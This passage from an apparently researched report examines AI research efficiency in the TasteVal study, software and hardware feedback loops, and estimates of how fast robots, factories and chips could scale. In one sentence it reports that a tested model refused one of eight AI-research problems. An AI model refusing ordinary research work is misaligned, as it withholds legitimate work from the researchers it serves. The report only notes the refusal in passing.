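A more direct test compares AI with people when both have the same chips. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) used eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The AI being tested described experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code and ran the experiments. This kept programming skill from affecting the comparison.

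Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a single H100, a data-centre chip, within a limit of 120 hours overall. The 24 human experts had the same limits and the same coding AI, and at least two tried each problem. For each problem, Jaffe and Sherburn compared how much chip time the best human attempt and the AI needed to reach the same score.

Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as these best attempts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its average covers seven problems because it refused the eighth. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

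The result supports Davidson's claim on the podcast that AI would plan scarce experiments better than people do. It also weakens the idea that a fixed stock of chips means a fixed supply of useful experiments. If the advantage carried over to the leading laboratories, it would be equivalent to making their chips 2.3 times as fast. If adding more workers of the present kind could raise the pace to at most 5.7 times today's, this advantage would raise that ceiling to about 13 times.

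Two further tests examine how far thinking can replace experiments. In one, Jaffe and Sherburn made an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, keep thinking while it waited for results. It began to write down numerical predictions and decide in advance when to abandon an experiment. Its efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38, but the confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the gain may be due to chance.

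In the other test, models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments. A model that can do this reliably doesn't need to run the experiments. The best models have closed about half the gap between the error from repeating the previous score and the smallest error that random variation would allow. On the current trend, models would close 90% of it by October 2030.

None of this measures the ceiling on how much extra thought can achieve with a fixed amount of compute. To find it, researchers would have to keep adding thought until more stopped helping. *TasteVal* compares people and models at only one small compute budget. Every experiment fits on a single chip and scoring usually takes less than ten minutes, so the test cannot show whether AI could do without near-frontier experiments.

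The tasks also have a clear score to aim for. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, although the drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks. Models now reach a given score with much less computation, but their final scores have improved more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. None of the 540 final submissions from 18 models contained a component new to the research literature. Neither did any of the human submissions, so this may reflect the tasks as much as the models.

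Cunningham and colleagues propose an experiment that would give direct evidence about the ceiling. A laboratory would give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute, then compare their progress. Using AI in place of human labour would make the experiment cheaper. A simpler option is to ask research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

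## Evidence on how fast laboratories, robots and factories can grow

A software intelligence explosion has to run on existing chips, but the wider economy can build more of whatever is scarce. Davidson's sixfold limit on GDP rises as the stock of machines grows, so the degree to which physical capital slows growth depends on how fast people and robots can add to that stock.

### How the ceiling rises

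Suppose a year's output is worth one third of the capital that produces it, people invest 25% of output, and 5% of capital wears out each year. Investment then equals 8.3% of capital, so the capital stock grows by about 3% a year after wear.

If abundant AI raised output sixfold with the same capital, a year's output would be worth twice the capital stock, so investing 25% of it would add 50% to that stock. After subtracting wear, capital would grow by 45% a year and double in about a year and a half. At that rate, the world would have ten times as many laboratories and factories in about five years.

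These are round numbers, not a forecast. The result depends on machines taking over physical work, because otherwise new factories will stand idle for lack of workers. It also depends on investment keeping pace with output. If people consumed most of the gain and invested only 10%, capital would grow by 15% a year and take more than four and a half years to double.

The example also assumes that spending turns into working factories at once. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu model construction time by making actual investment an average of past spending. With an average delay of two years, their method reduces growth in the example from 45% to about 27%, so capital takes two and a half years to double. Because projects can overlap, a two-year construction time does not limit the economy to one doubling every two years.

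In Epoch AI's *GATE* model, the price of adding an amount I to a capital stock K in one year includes an extra cost for haste:

cost = I + a·I² / (2K)

Here a, measured in years, sets how much extra it costs to expand capital quickly. If a is 2, expanding capital by 8% costs 8% more than the normal price, and expanding it by 50% costs 50% more. This value, chosen only for illustration, would reduce growth in the example from 45% to about 32%. In the model, costs rise even more steeply for computing hardware, because a chip plant takes roughly 1.6 to 2.2 years to build and its suppliers cannot easily expand.

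### Three feedback loops

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three ways AI could speed up its own improvement. In the software loop, AI develops better algorithms. In the chip technology loop, it designs better chips for existing plants to make. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chip plants, along with the mines and machines that supply them.

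| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Possible growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Months to train a new model | about 50% | about a trillion times |
| Chip technology | Months to adapt plants and many months to make the chips | about 65% | about a million times |
| Chip production | Years to build new plants | about 80% | about 100,000 times, using energy captured on Earth |

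A feedback loop accelerates if doubling its inputs more than doubles its output. For software, the central estimate is 1.2 doublings of output for each doubling of research effort, but the range is 0.4 to 3.6. In chip production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so even a small improvement in their design makes the loop accelerate. Scarce raw materials could weaken this loop, although innovation has made up for such shortages in the past.

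The loop most likely to accelerate is therefore also the slowest to start. In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues find fairly plausible, software and chip design are not enough to accelerate progress. AI improves at about its 2020–2024 pace until chip production expands, and progress becomes extremely fast only later. So a shortage of experiment compute could prevent a software intelligence explosion but only delay a broader one. The percentages are rough judgements that leave out regulation and conflict.

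### The industrial explosion

Davidson and Hadshar (2025) apply the same reasoning to the whole physical economy in *The Industrial Explosion*, which they call a rough research note. They describe three stages.

In the first stage, people do the physical work while AI directs them. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold: twofold from more productive workers, threefold from better-run firms and twofold from office workers moving to manual jobs. They base the first figure on the best workers in a firm, who produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average worker, and the second on the best firms, which produce about three times as much as the average firm.

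A tenfold increase is probably too high for an economy with its present equipment. It exceeds even Davidson's earlier guess of sixfold, although that guess was about GDP. Some top firms are also ahead partly because they have better machines, which AI instructions cannot supply, and doubling the number of workers would require more tools or extra shifts.

In the second stage, robots replace human workers, and factories full of robots build more robots and factories. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate that the number of robots would at first double in about a year.

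US manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital. If all that output were new capital, the stock would double in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar expect better management by AI to shorten this by a factor of two to four. They think running factories at night would more than make up for the labour costs that this calculation ignores. Their final estimate of the doubling time is a year or less.

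The other calculation is of how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night and was twice as productive as an average person could do $240,000 worth of work a year. At a cost of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. Building new factories costs more than the rent included in that price, especially when construction is rushed, which raises the estimate to between one and two years. Using cheap AI labour to produce the robots lowers it to about one year.

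Davidson and Hadshar are less certain than the figure of one year suggests, since they conclude in their appendix that initial doubling times are "on the order of a few years". The manufacturing figures also include food, drugs and cars. Plants that make these cannot easily switch to making machine tools, and they rely on mines and power stations that the figures leave out.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, calculates how fast the economy could grow if robots did all the work and output went into expansion. The calculation uses US government tables that record what 402 industries buy from one another and what equipment each one holds. Using 2017 production methods, the economy could double in about a year, or in well under two years with construction delays. If it reinvested only half its output, it would double every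 20 months.

The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because Binder helped suggest the manufacturing calculation to Davidson and Hadshar, and both approaches assume robots that can already do all the physical work. Binder's figure is also for an economy made up mainly of machinery, materials, energy and factories, which today's economy would first have to become.

Binder therefore modelled the start separately. Even if AGI arrived today, total production would take several years to double. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and two more to double again. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions a year within a few years. Machine tools would be scarce at first, and the prices of physical goods would rise before they fell.

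### How far the doubling could speed up

Robots would multiply faster as they became cheaper to make. Based on related industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the cost of robots to halve after every one to five doublings of production. Suppose it takes three doublings, the first doubling lasts a year, and each halving of cost also halves the doubling time. The first three doublings would then take three years, the next three a year and a half, and the three after that nine months. If this pattern never stopped, the number of robots would become infinite after six years, so it must end before then.

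Davidson and Hadshar expect that limit to be energy. Five percent of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 100 trillion robots using 100 watts each, about as much as a human body uses. That is a billion times the roughly 100,000 humanoid robots built by 2025, or 30 doublings. By the end of those doublings, the calculated doubling time would be a few hours if costs halved every three doublings, and a few days if they halved every five.

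The third stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines assemble products from very small parts. Davidson and Hadshar suggest doubling times of days or weeks, because fruit flies can double in number in about a day and rats in about six weeks. This comparison, like Davidson's 2023 comparison with insects, ignores the long supply chains that machines need. In Forethought's January 2026 interview *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill also discuss the case for weekly doubling, and argue that self-reinforcing growth is more likely in physical industry than in software.

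Materials seem less likely than energy to set the final limit. Mining makes up only about 1% of output in Binder's tables, so even much more expensive ores would barely slow growth. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold. At today's costs, replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear power would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years.

These arguments concern total supply, but a shortage of one part can still hold up production for years. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that any type of equipment whose cost falls slowly could delay the rest.

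### What the economic models predict

Erdil and Besiroglu assess nine objections to explosive growth, meaning more than 30% a year. They think each objection is unlikely to prevent it, but they still consider explosive growth this century only about as likely as not (33% to 66% on their scale) if AI can do most or all jobs.

On physical capital, they compare the 30% threshold with China's growth, which held at about 10% a year and reached about 15% in its best years. They consider another doubling of that rate plausible with AI's help. Energy use could grow about a thousandfold and built-up land nearly a hundredfold before either reached its limit. However, they put some weight on a simpler historical argument. Growth has sped up about 30-fold since the agricultural era and met one new bottleneck, population growth. They estimate from this a 40% chance that another bottleneck appears before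 growth speeds up tenfold again, although their final estimate is lower.

They find slow automation of physical work one of the more convincing objections. If output rose 10,000-fold over 80 years, average growth would be only about 12% a year. They answer that existing estimates of the gap between early and full automation imply a delay of at most 30 to 40 years. The last tasks to be automated also matter most, because they still hold back production, so even steady automation would produce a late surge in growth.

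*GATE* can simulate this process. It assumes that tasks depend on one another quite strongly, with a rho of −0.65. In *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), the standard settings produce growth above 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks, and above 30% a year once it can do roughly 50% to 70%. These results already include the extra cost of rapid investment.

Potlogea and Ho think the standard forecast is far too fast, since it includes 23% growth in 2027. They reran the model with three more obstacles: companies undervalue research because others share the benefits, investors suspect that AI may never do more than 30% of tasks, and workers who lose their jobs to AI cannot move to other tasks. In this version, growth is 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, and it still becomes explosive around full automation.

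This shows that growth can continue despite severe obstacles, but not how long it would take to build enough robots. *GATE* assumes that AI without a body can replace all human labour, and it does not separate manual tasks from mental ones. It also leaves out improvements in non-AI technology, which would make growth faster. Another reason for caution is that the model's estimate of the best level of AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, about 50 times the largest project that Potlogea and Ho mention.

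Binder is less worried about a few tasks that only people can do. If one task in 20 still needed people, workers from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before running short of labour. This requires workers to be able to change jobs, which Potlogea and Ho's third obstacle prevents.

### Regulation and physical experiments

Governments could forbid AI from doing certain jobs, restrict large training runs or refuse permits for factories. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that the size of AI data centres makes regulation easier at first. They doubt that regulation would hold for decades, because training becomes cheaper and countries that permit AI would gain a lot. Their main example is England, which tried from the 1780s to the 1840s to stop skilled workers and machines from leaving the country but was defeated by smuggling. Binder similarly argues that production would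 move to whichever state or country allowed it.

Competition is a good argument against expecting a permanent worldwide ban, but rules can also slow growth by making each project take longer. In the illustrative case, increasing the average delay from two years to four would reduce growth from 27% to about 22% a year, which is still far above anything on record.

In Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, an interview Fin Moorhouse published in July 2026, Binder says output would double roughly every year even under heavy regulation. A reader who reposted the interview on a forum objected that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is. The objection is fair, because the production tables measure what industry could do without accounting for what governments and owners would choose.

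Physical experiments matter less for copying factories than for inventing better ones. Binder assumes no new technology in the calculation, so an economy could go through its first doublings without waiting for discoveries. It would still need robots that can do all the work, and developing them takes real-world tests. Davidson and Hadshar agree that some technologies may not start advancing faster until an industrial explosion has begun, because researchers need more facilities for experiments.

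Later doublings depend more on experiments. Davidson and Hadshar assume that twice as many robots allow about twice as much data collection and testing. But in the past, costs fell over years or decades, which left time for long tests to finish. If the number of robots doubled every few weeks, a one-year durability test would end many doublings later. Manufacturers could build on untested designs or wait for the results, but neither would smoothly continue past trends.

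### What robot and chip production show so far

Robot production gives an early measure of how fast the physical side is growing. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimated output in 2025 and its doubling time since 2022:

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | about 81,000 | 10 months |
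| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | about 3.5 years |
| Drones | about 16 million | about 2.7 years |

The figure for humanoids is consistent with yearly doubling, but production started from a tiny base, and most buyers want them for research or publicity. Robotic arms do far more factory work today, and their production is growing much more slowly. Limited demand may explain part of the difference, because current arms can do only a limited range of jobs.

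Denain and Rivière looked at wars to see what much stronger demand could achieve. US fighter production had been growing 1.25-fold a year. After the Second World War raised demand, it grew 2.8-fold a year, doubling about every eight months. Synthetic rubber was slower to start, and the United States took four years to build the industry from almost nothing, even with wartime funding.

Factories and gears are the main limits on producing humanoid robots. Building a new plant takes six to nine months in China when everything goes well, and two years or more in most Western countries. Each robot also needs precision gear units called reducers at its joints. Even if robot makers bought the entire current supply of reducers, they could build only about 500,000 humanoids a year.

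Denain and Rivière imagine that demand surges at the end of 2027, when the world makes about 200,000 humanoids a year. They think 1.5 to 3 million a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million is plausible. Even the lowest figure implies that production doubles about once a year under human management, without counting robots that build robots. This supports fast early growth in robotics, but it is much weaker evidence that all physical capital could double so quickly, because a small industry can draw workers, parts and buildings from a large economy. Ten million robots a year is also a hundredth of the billion that Davidson, writing in 2023, considered possible.

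AI chip production is a larger-scale example of fast growth. Davidson and colleagues report that the chip designer NVIDIA's revenue from AI chips doubled about every 12 months up to early 2025. Revenue is only a rough measure of the number of chips, because it can also rise with prices. Still, this growth suggests that an industry whose plants take around two years to build can double its output of a product in much less time than that, at least while it can shift existing capacity to that product.
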